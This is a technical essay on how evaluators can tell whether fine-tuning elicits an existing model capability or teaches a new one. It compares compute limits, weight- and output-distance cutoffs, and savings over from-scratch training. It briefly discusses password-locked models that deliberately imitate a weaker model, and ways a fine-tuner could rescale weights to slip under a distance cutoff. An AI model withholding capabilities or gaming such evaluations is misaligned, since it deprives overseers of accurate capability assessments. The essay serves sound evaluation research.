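Limiting fine-tuning compute to a share of pretraining compute excludes a randomly initialized network, but for a bad reason. The network has had no pretraining, so calculating the share means dividing by zero. If we treat the share as infinite, the network fails every test that requires any fine-tuning, even one as easy as learning to print a fixed sentence. This result doesn't depend on the network's weights or the difficulty of the task.

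A small change to the example makes the measure give the wrong result. Suppose somebody uses 10^26 FLOP to train a random network on strings of random characters, from which it learns no English. 1% of its pretraining compute is 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. With that much fine-tuning on real text, the network could probably learn to write fluent English, and the evaluator would have to conclude that it could already do so before fine-tuning. The measure also allows more fine-tuning compute to a developer who wastes compute in pretraining than to one who trains an equally good model efficiently.

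One fix is to train the randomly initialized network with the same number of FLOP that the pretrained model gets for fine-tuning. That comparison is informative, but it relies on a from-scratch baseline instead of on fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute.

The share also works poorly in cases where the model is known to have lacked the capability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models strongly resisted fine-tuning, but even the longest runs used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. With a limit of 1%, an evaluator would have credited these models with knowledge that the researchers had deliberately kept from them. For a single new fact or an invented operation like ◇, even a limit of one part in a million may be too high.

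### One percent of a growing number

OpenAI scaled up pretraining compute by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. One percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute would therefore be enough to pretrain GPT-1 about 10,000 times.

For a model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 1% allows 5 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning. That is about sixteen times the compute used to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for a total of about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Since a sixteenth of the allowance was enough to turn random weights into GPT-3, it's very hard to maintain that a fine-tuning run of this size can only bring out capabilities the model already had.

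The European Commission still has a reasonable argument for using a share of pretraining compute. Training on the same documents takes more compute for a larger model, because each token passes through more weights, so a fixed FLOP limit would be easier for modifiers of small models to stay below. But pretraining datasets have grown along with models. Suppose the model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP has 2 trillion weights, which implies about 42 trillion tokens of pretraining. One percent of its pretraining compute is then enough to fine-tune it on about 420 billion tokens, still more text than GPT-3 was trained on in all.

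Small models can have the same problem. The Commission's guidelines include examples of a language model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and another with 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion. Under a 1% limit, the first model could be fine-tuned on 33 billion tokens and the second on 360 billion. The smaller model is allowed about eleven times as much fine-tuning text only because its developer pretrained it on more text.

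California's fixed amount doesn't grow with pretraining compute. For a model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 is 6%. The earlier draft's 25% would have been 1.25 × 10^26, more than the bill's compute threshold for a covered model trained from scratch. But a fixed amount becomes outdated as better methods get more out of each operation. The bill would have let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027.

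### Reinforcement learning and the size of the budget

Everything developers did after pretraining once fit easily within a limit of 1% of pretraining compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model and 5,000 for all the fine-tuning afterwards, about 0.2% as much (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Part of that fine-tuning trained the model to imitate DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which had required training of their own. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, still described the amounts AI companies spent on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

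This changed quickly. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by Kourabi and Patel, two of the firm's analysts, attributes major recent gains in capability to increases in reinforcement learning compute. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours, but fine-tuning and repeated testing took a "non-trivial share". Additional training took a much larger share for a coding model that the software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the model's compute. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor's training took 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot's, which is 17 times the Commission's threshold of a third. Some of Cursor's training was continued pretraining, so the share for reinforcement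 learning alone is lower.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This trend may not continue indefinitely. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute.

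Large reinforcement learning runs make it unclear which compute counts as the original training. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, after which the model can solve hard mathematics problems. An evaluator testing the finished model may reasonably count both amounts as its original training. But if the question is whether the *base* model could already solve the problems, the reinforcement learning is the fine-tuning, and it used 50% as much compute as pretraining. Under almost any cutoff, the evaluator would conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model mathematics, even if it only made the model more likely to use methods it already had.

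Much of the compute in RL fine-tuning is not used to update the model's weights. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running the grader, and recommends reporting the amounts separately. Suppose the trainer generates four attempts for every one the model learns from. For each token the model learns from, generation then takes about 8 FLOP per weight, counting the discarded attempts, and the update takes 6, so generation accounts for 57% of the compute, excluding grading. A supervised run would use less than half as much compute to train the model on the same successful attempts.

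Measuring cost instead of FLOP, as Anthropic's policy did, changes the share again. The research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. If reinforcement learning accounts for 10% of a run's FLOP, it would account for about 18% of the cost.

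### Compute as a measure of what outsiders can afford

Compute is still one of the easiest things to report about a fine-tuning run. An evaluator who knows the model's size and the number of tokens can use the 6ND estimate. Otherwise, the evaluator can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates. Evaluators should state whether the figure includes failed runs or only the final one, since finding good settings can take many attempts.

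Compute can also be converted into dollars, which are more useful than percentages for deciding whether to release a model's weights. If a GPU costs $2 per hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, LIMA's fine-tuning would cost about $10. The 5 × 10^24 FLOP that a 1% limit allows on a very large model would cost about $11 million. A student could afford the first, but the second would require a well-funded company or a state.

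These figures show what somebody could make of the model, though, not what it could already do. Fine-tuning taught O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models material they had never read, yet the longest run would cost only about $30 at the same prices. An outsider would probably find it harder to assemble the right texts than to pay for the compute.

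## Measuring how far the weights or the outputs have moved

An evaluator can measure how far fine-tuning moved the model's weights or outputs, instead of counting the examples or FLOP it used. The rationale is that a small change to a large network is enough to adjust an existing skill but not to create one. If the model passes a test of the capability after moving less than some chosen distance, the evaluator concludes that the model already had it.

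Weight-space distance treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers. If W₀ is the list before fine-tuning and W the list afterwards, the relative distance is

‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, a model with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. If fine-tuning changes them to 3.3 and 4.4, the change has a norm of 0.5, so the relative distance is 10%.

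Function-space distance compares outputs, usually by KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, average this quantity over a stated collection of inputs:

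D = average over inputs x of KL(original model's outputs on x ‖ fine-tuned model's outputs on x)

### Why a wide random network barely moves

A cutoff is supposed to exclude random networks, but one based on relative weight-space distance fails to. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved that a sufficiently wide two-layer network can fit its training data perfectly while every neuron's weights stay close to their random starting values. This is called lazy training.

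One simple case is a network with d inputs and m hidden ReLU neurons. Its output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, each with a fixed random sign, divided by √m. Training changes only the weights between the inputs and the neurons, which start as random numbers with an average square of 1. The only training example is an input vector of length 1, and training has to raise the network's output on it by 1.

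1. About half of the neurons are active on this input. If each active neuron's weights move a distance s in the most useful direction, the output rises by (m/2) × s/√m, which is s√m/2.
2. Raising the output by 1 therefore takes s = 2/√m. With 10,000 neurons each active one moves 0.02, and with a million it moves 0.002.
3. The total movement is the square root of (m/2) × s², which is √2, or about 1.4. The width has canceled out.
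4. The starting weights have a norm of about √(md), which does grow with the width.

More training examples require more movement, but the total still doesn't grow with the network's width, m. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved an upper limit on the total movement. Its main term is √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where y lists the right answers and H depends only on the angles between the inputs. Neither this term nor the others grow with m.

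Suppose the input has 100 dimensions and fitting the data requires moving the weights a total distance of 5. With 10,000 neurons, the norm of the starting weights is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, so the relative distance is 0.5%. With a million neurons, the starting norm is 10,000 and the relative distance is 0.05%. The first network would fail a cutoff of 0.1% and the second would pass, although both started with random weights and learned the same data. Any network wider than 250,000 neurons would pass, and lowering the cutoff to 0.01% would only raise that width to 25 million.

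The proofs need extremely wide networks. In the version of the theorem that Arora and colleagues quote, the required width grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so 100 examples would require a trillion neurons before counting the other factors. But the effect also appears at ordinary sizes. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width grew, the relative change in the weights fell in proportion to 1/√width in the first and last layers and 1/width in the middle layers. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that the distance from the starting weights fell more slowly with width for networks trained on rotated images.

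Using the absolute distance instead would remove the advantage of width in this example but cause the opposite problem in large models. Adding random noise of typical size 0.005 to every weight moves a model with 500 million weights a distance of about 112, and a model with 32 billion weights about 894. Under a fixed absolute cutoff, the same tiny change per weight would count as eight times larger in the second model.

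### What lazily trained networks fail to learn

In lazy training, the weights hardly move, so the network behaves like a linear approximation of itself, in which each weight has a fixed effect on each output. This kind of training can combine the random features the neurons already compute, but it can't develop new ones.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, measured that cost on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two kinds of wide image network normally and then in the lazy regime:

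| Network | Normal training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Two older methods, which are much simpler than normal training and don't learn features, scored 82.3% and 84.2%, both better than the lazy networks. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. They don't deny that very wide networks become lazy, but they argue that the networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

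This considerably weakens the case against weight-space distance. Nobody has shown that a random network could learn to write malware while its weights moved by 0.05%, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it would learn badly. But guessing gets only 10% on CIFAR-10, and an evaluator who set the passing score at 50% would credit both lazy networks with recognizing the photographs. The cutoff works only if lazy training can't reach the passing score on the task, and evaluators rarely know that in advance.

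Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes the network lazy, just as widening it does, provided that its initial output is zero. A trainer can arrange this by subtracting the initial output. If the constant is ten times as large, the weights move about a tenth as far. Chizat and colleagues set the constant to ten million for their lazy networks. A fine-tuner could therefore use a large constant to pass a weight-space cutoff without widening the network.

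### The same function with different weights

Weight-space distance can also be large when the network's function hasn't changed. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU neurons. The first multiplies its input by 3 and its output by 1. The second multiplies its input by 1 and its output by 2. For any positive input x, the network computes 3x + 2x = 5x. If we swap the neurons, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights, with input weights first, changes from (3, 1, 1, 2) to (1, 3, 2, 1). The distance between the two lists is 82% of the original list's norm.

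In a wide layer with independent random weights, shuffling all the neurons gives a relative distance of about 141%, because the new list of weights is essentially unrelated to the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons, so this problem won't arise by accident when an evaluator compares a model with its own fine-tuned version. It matters more when comparing separately trained models.

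Rescaling is a more practical concern. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 100 multiplies its output by 100, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 cancels this exactly. Suppose a network's incoming and outgoing weights each have a norm of 10, and fine-tuning moves only the outgoing weights, by a distance of 1. The relative distance is about 7%. If someone rescales the network this way before fine-tuning, the incoming weights have a norm of 1,000, and the outgoing weights need to move by only 0.01 to produce the same change in behavior. The relative distance is now 0.001%, although the network computes the same functions before and after fine-tuning as in the first case. Transformers allow a similar rescaling. An attention layer multiplies by a value matrix and later by an output matrix, so multiplying one and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged.

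Weights can also drift during ordinary training with little effect on behavior. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared saved copies of Pythia, a family of open language models, from late in pretraining. The squared distance between the weights grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence grew roughly with the number of steps to the power 0.2, so ten times as many steps multiplied the squared weight distance by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 1.6. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many sets of weights produce the same function.

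### Changes to few weights or in few directions

An evaluator might count how many weights changed, or in how many directions they moved, instead of how far. Fine-tuning often works even with very tight limits on either count. Gröger and colleagues cite studies in which it succeeded by changing only 0.01% of the weights, or the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) and a new output layer. LoRA limits the rank of the change, and one adapter reached 91% on grade-school math problems with only 13 trained numbers.

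Intrinsic dimension is a related measure. The trainer picks a few random directions in weight space, for example 200, and lets the weights move only along combinations of them. Training then has only 200 numbers to adjust, although every weight in the model may change. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions needed to reach a given score. It is often surprisingly small for pretrained language models, which suggests that fine-tuning makes a simple adjustment to something complicated that was already there.

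But an update in few directions can still move the weights far. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) searched for better versions of Qwen models along combinations of just 64 random directions. They scaled each step so that the weights moved as far as they would if every weight received its own random change at the same noise level. Limits on dimension and distance are therefore separate, and a model can meet either one while far exceeding the other.

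Even 0.01% of a large model's weights can store a lot of new information. A limit of 64 directions is much stricter, because 64 numbers can store very little. It is strict because it limits how much information the fine-tuner can add to the model, not how far the weights can move.

### Measuring the outputs instead

Function-space distance avoids the problems with swapping and rescaling, because a change that leaves every output the same has a distance of zero. It also handles the random network better. A random network gives each of 50,000 tokens about the same probability, so its loss is about 15.6 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the text they used contains about 0.71 bits per byte. A random network of any width would therefore have to move by roughly 3 bits per byte to become a good language model.

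That is a long way by the standards of language models. Kishino and colleagues estimated the distances between many models from the probabilities that each gave to the same 10,000 passages of text:

| Models compared | Typical KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia models 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia models trained from different random starts | 0.1 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
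| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Under a cutoff of 1 bit per byte, most ordinary fine-tuning would count as elicitation, but training a randomly initialized network into a general language model would not. The fine-tuning figures are medians from 66 pairs of models.

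The row for rounding casts doubt on any finer distinction. Developers round a model's weights (quantization) to save memory, and nobody would say this teaches the model anything. Yet rounding moved the outputs slightly further than typical fine-tuning did. If a cutoff of 0.42 separated elicitation from teaching, typical fine-tuning would count as elicitation and rounding as teaching.

The distance also depends on the inputs. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's outputs by 2 bits per byte on chemistry questions and leaves all its other outputs alone. The average distance is 0.02 bits per byte if chemistry questions make up 1% of the test text, and 2 if they make up all of it. An evaluator could put the model on either side of a cutoff between those values by choosing the test text. Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from the same collection gave very similar results,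 but they didn't test other kinds of text.

If the distance is measured on general text, a model can learn something new while its outputs barely move. After training on forty examples of the invented operation a ◇ b = 3a − b, a model may assign almost the same probabilities as before to any passage without a ◇ in it. A trainer can also add a penalty for changing the outputs on other inputs. With this penalty, even a random network might learn to judge whether parentheses balance while still producing gibberish on everything else, and its distance on general text would be close to zero.

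### Why measuring on the task doesn't help

Measuring how far the outputs have moved on the task itself creates a dilemma, because a model that withholds a skill has to change its outputs a great deal to show it.

The KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning can be the same whether fine-tuning reveals an existing capability or adds a new one. For example, a model that can already answer a chemistry question might begin its reply with a refusal 99% of the time and with the correct answer 1% of the time. If fine-tuning reverses these percentages, the KL divergence for this first choice alone is 6.5 bits. A second model, with no chemistry capability, might give a particular wrong answer 99% of the time. If fine-tuning makes it give the correct answer 99% of the time, the KL divergence is again 6.5 bits.

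On the task, a strict cutoff rejects the model that was withholding the capability, while a loose one admits the model that had to learn it. On unrelated text, both models may barely change. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are a real example of the first problem. Without the password, they imitated a much weaker model, so unlocking them meant replacing entire solutions. Someone who knew the password could check whether the unlocked model's outputs resembled those it gave with the password, but they would not need fine-tuning to find out what the model could do.

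The size of a change also says little about how useful it is. For small changes to the weights, Yuan and colleagues use the approximation

D ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher matrix, records how sensitive the outputs are to movement in each direction. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of length 0.1 gives a D of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. Equal distances in weight space can thus differ by a factor of 10,000 in function space.

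Fine-tuning can move a model's outputs the same distance and have opposite results. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions paired with only their final answers. The fine-tuned model's outputs moved steadily further from the original's, while its scores on reasoning tests first fell and never rose much above their starting level. Training only some of the layers on the same kind of data improved the target task and preserved the model's reasoning.

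Zhou and Xie (2026) argue in *Fora* that a capability depends on particular directions in a network's internal activations, and that distances between weights or outputs are only proxies for whether training disturbs those directions. They taught a small Qwen model a new language task while trying to preserve its translation ability. When they protected the directions that translation used, the model's perplexity on translation (an error measure where lower is better) ended at 4.39, close to the target of 4.35. When they protected the directions in which the weights were largest, it ended at 4.86. Their experiments concern forgetting an old capability, so they don't show how to recognize a new one, but they suggest that where a change falls matters more than how large it is.

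### Task experts near the pretrained weights

Perhaps the neighborhood around a model's weights is more informative than the distance to any one fine-tuned version. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, without any training, and tested whether the result did better on a task. They define solution density as the probability that such a random change improves the score by at least a given margin:

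density(margin) = P[score(W₀ + noise) ≥ score(W₀) + margin]

In Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density of weight changes that improved performance rose with model size. Such changes were rare around the small models and common around the large ones, where Gan and Isola call them a thicket. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt. It tries up to several thousand random changes, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and has the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. With the same compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods. This looks like strong evidence that the capability was already there, because random noise contains no information about mathematics. That information comes only from the selection, and choosing one change out of 5,000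 conveys at most about 12 bits.

The method also excludes the random network, at least on the task they tried. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, RandOpt scored close to zero at every size when it started from a network without pretraining. A search near random weights could still succeed on easy tasks. Gan and Isola mention that researchers in 2001 solved some benchmark problems of the time by guessing a network's weights at random.

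It is less clear what the improvements consist of. On grade-school math problems, a RandOpt ensemble built from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 from problems the original model had got wrong. Gan and Isola leave open how far the method can go beyond the original model's abilities, and its gains leveled off for large models and large numbers of guesses.

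Seven months later, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but challenged the explanation. They left the weights alone and added random numbers to the model's final token scores, then selected and voted as before. Each version slightly favored some tokens over others, in the same way on every question. On MATH500, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of guesses and 80.7% with five times as many. In a larger comparison of 28 combinations of models and tasks, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22.

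Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. On strong models, ordinary random sampling followed by a majority vote did about as well without any selection. They conclude that useful structure near the pretrained weights isn't needed to explain these results, but they don't rule out that it exists.

Tests of single models support them in part. Cendra and colleagues looked for one better model instead of fifty models that vote. On MATH500, the best candidates from their search had scored well on the selection examples but did slightly worse than the original models on new problems. But on Countdown, some single models beat the originals. The smallest Qwen model improved from 0.35% to 9.34% on average, and one lucky run with a larger model improved from 15.54% to 34.45%.

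For an evaluator, the challenge weakens the claim about distance but not the claim about capability. If a model with frozen weights solves more problems after someone slightly adjusts its token scores and takes a vote among its answers, the original weights already supplied nearly all of the capability. The count of nearby experts adds little to that evidence and can mislead, since changing only the answer format of a chemistry test might make a large share of random neighbors count as "experts".

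### One constant vector per layer

In November 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small interventions work. They measured how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and split the change into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, the constant part accounted for 83% of the change made by LoRA adapters, measured by squared length. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the improvement.

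They then trained the constant part directly. Their "shift adapter" adds one fixed vector to the hidden states after each layer. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% for the original models to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. Because the adapter adds the same vectors for every question, the frozen model has to work out the answer to each one.

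This limits the kind of change rather than its size. Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise the added vectors have to be. Across nine behaviors, such as answering in a certain language, at least half of the improvement remained when they multiplied the vectors by anything from 0.61 to 1.86 or rotated them by up to 50 degrees. Two sets of vectors trained separately for the same behavior also lay in one connected region, with a median of 99% of the improvement remaining at the worst point on the straight line between them.

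These regions are sets of vectors added to the hidden states rather than sets of weights, but they are related to thickets. When Gröger and colleagues randomly changed the weights, they found no experts for the quarter of behaviors with the narrowest regions, but found experts for 17% of the behaviors in the quarter with the widest. They suggest that a random change to the weights produces an expert when it pushes the hidden states into the right region.

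Barely trained models provide the best test of the shift adapter as a cutoff. Gröger and colleagues tested LoRA and the shift adapter on copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the shift adapter could do so for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two did about equally well. At the earlier point, LoRA seems to have taught the model something that the shift adapter's constant vector couldn't bring out. Raising the number of examples or the amount of compute might not have revealed this difference, because LoRA would have passed in both cases.

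But the shift adapter can also teach a model something new. Two of the nine behaviors follow arbitrary rules that the model can't have learned in pretraining: a letter cipher and a table of randomly paired words. The constant part of LoRA's change preserved less of the improvement on these two (74%) than on other behaviors, yet a shift adapter trained on them directly did as well as LoRA. The adapter's vectors stored the table, and the model supplied only the ability to look up words in it.

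Gröger and colleagues therefore also require the constant vectors to work on inputs that weren't in the training data. This excludes a memorized table, but it may not exclude the operation ◇. A fixed vector might be enough to make a model multiply by 3 and subtract, and the model would then get new sums right as well. In that case, the model would have learned the rule from the fine-tuning examples, even though it could already do the arithmetic.

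## Comparing the cost of fine-tuning with the cost of training from scratch

Forty training examples may be far too few to learn chemistry from and more than enough to learn to print one sentence. Whether a fine-tuning run is small depends on how much training the task takes in the first place. An evaluator can measure that by training a randomly initialized network with the same architecture until it reaches the same passing score. A capability then counts as latent to the extent that fine-tuning reaches it more cheaply:

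savings = 1 − (cost of fine-tuning ÷ cost of training from scratch)

Fine-tuning and training from scratch can be compared in examples, tokens or FLOP, as long as both runs use the same unit. If a randomly initialized network needs 10,000 examples, a pretrained model that needs 200 uses 98% fewer, and one that needs 9,000 uses 10% fewer.

A random network has savings of zero, because fine-tuning it *is* training from scratch. (Some random starts learn faster than others, so the evaluator should average over several.) This answers the trivialization objection, because even if unlimited fine-tuning eventually teaches a random network every task, its savings on all of them are still zero. The measure also gives sensible results in two cases that other cutoffs handled badly. A network pretrained on random characters would probably learn English about as slowly as a new one, so its savings would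 be close to zero however much compute its pretraining took. A very wide network gains no savings from its width, since the baseline network is equally wide.

The comparison works poorly for easy tasks, though. Suppose a randomly initialized network can learn to judge whether parentheses balance from 2,000 examples, while a model that has this skill but withholds it needs 5,000. The savings are then −150%, even though the model already had the skill.

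### Savings as a measure of memory

Psychologists have used the same measure since the 19th century. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described memorizing lists of nonsense syllables, waiting, and then measuring how much work it took to learn them again. If a list takes 1,000 seconds to learn at first and 660 seconds to relearn, the savings are 34%. SuperMemo, a company that sells language courses, gives Ebbinghaus's savings as 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after one day, and 21% after 31 days. Relearning can reveal traces of a list that a person can no longer recite, much as evaluators hope fine-tuning will reveal skills that a model doesn't show.

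But Ebbinghaus used a different baseline. He compared the work of relearning a list with the work of memorizing a "similar but entirely new series", as quoted in the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the book. The same adult did the learning in both cases, so his general ability to memorize canceled out. A random network lacks the general abilities that a pretrained network has, so comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch doesn't cancel them out.

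Matuschak also notes that Ebbinghaus memorized stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan* with perhaps a tenth of the repetitions that nonsense syllables would have required. With nonsense syllables as the baseline, a stanza he had never read would show savings of about 90%.

### How much Python a model can learn from English

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining can replace. At OpenAI, they trained transformers of many sizes on Python code alone, and fine-tuned others on Python after pretraining them on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much *more* Python a network of the same size would have needed from scratch to predict Python equally well. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T. If the fine-tuned model used D_F characters of Python, the savings in data are

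savings = D_T ÷ (D_F + D_T)

As long as Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here N is the number of weights, leaving out those for the vocabulary. For pretraining on text, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. So a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, gets 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters' worth of Python from its pretraining. That is about 475 times as much as it saw in fine-tuning, and the savings are 99.8%. (For this particular model, the measured curves give a factor of about 1,000. The formula is a fit to all the runs together.)

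When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. Pretraining would then be worth about 546 million characters of data to the same model, nearly four times as much as before, but the savings would rise only from 99.79% to 99.95%. Because savings bunch up near 100%, evaluators should also report how much data fine-tuning and training from scratch each require.

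These models had learned very little Python before fine-tuning, so savings of 99.8% don't show that a model could already program. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether scraps of Python in the pretraining text could explain the result. Without any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data grew 4.5 times, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the text. Part of the explanation may be that Python files contain English, in comments and in the names of functions.

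Pretraining can also hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues trained models with a million weights on more than 100 million characters of Python, the models trained from scratch did better than the pretrained ones. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could make good use of, so no finite value for the savings from pretraining would be correct for them. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights. They suggest that better training settings might prevent it and that large models might behave differently.

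Later work extended the measurements beyond Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at 15 points in pretraining, on five kinds of data. The fitted formula for the prediction error was

error = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the error that no training can remove. The constants differ for each kind of data. The first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as pretraining continues, but G, the "transfer gap", remains. Where G is large, the model will need a lot of fine-tuning data however long its pretraining lasts.

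The gap was 2.570 for an encyclopedia of an invented universe and 0.166 for recent mathematics papers, which seems reasonable. But it was larger for a collection of company emails that was in the pretraining data (0.595) than for the mathematics papers, which came out too late to be included. It was also fairly small for the genome of a house cat (0.548), which Barnett explains by saying that the genome has little structure for a model to learn. So a small gap may reflect a task with little to learn, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to what the model has already read.

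### Relearning what a model was meant to forget

Unlearning researchers have a reason to measure savings. If a model relearns the removed material quickly, the unlearning probably only hid it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. The Anamnesis Index divides relearn time by the time that a model trained without the data would need. The index equals 1 minus the savings, so a value near 1 suggests that the knowledge is gone.

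*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that relearning speed can reveal a difference between models that their outputs don't. Lee, Foote and colleagues pretrained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

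Another network, randomly initialized and then trained to copy the English-only model, later learned Korean at about the same speed as that model, so the copying itself wasn't what made the bilingual model fast. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. The comparison works because all three models had the same architecture and ended up with nearly the same English. If the baseline had been an untrained network, it would have had to learn much more than Korean, and the English-only model would have looked as if it knew some Korean too.

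Many unlearning studies report only how much accuracy returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, the model Yi-6B scored 78.90% on the material before unlearning, zero afterwards and 78.21% after relearning. But the relearning could have taught the model the material again instead of restoring knowledge it still had.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show how much a control can change the conclusion. They took image classifiers that had unlearned one class of photographs, such as one of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tried to restore it by retraining only the last layer, using artificial vectors instead of photographs. They assigned the missing class to the vectors with the classifier's least confident predictions, and kept the classifier's own labels for an equal number with its most confident predictions. As a control, they did the same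 to networks that had never been trained on the class. The table gives average accuracy on real photographs of the missing class after retraining.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| Unlearned by "Finetune" | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| Unlearned by "SalUn" | 80.9% | 35.7% |
| Unlearned by "Bad Teacher" | 96.2% | 97.1% |

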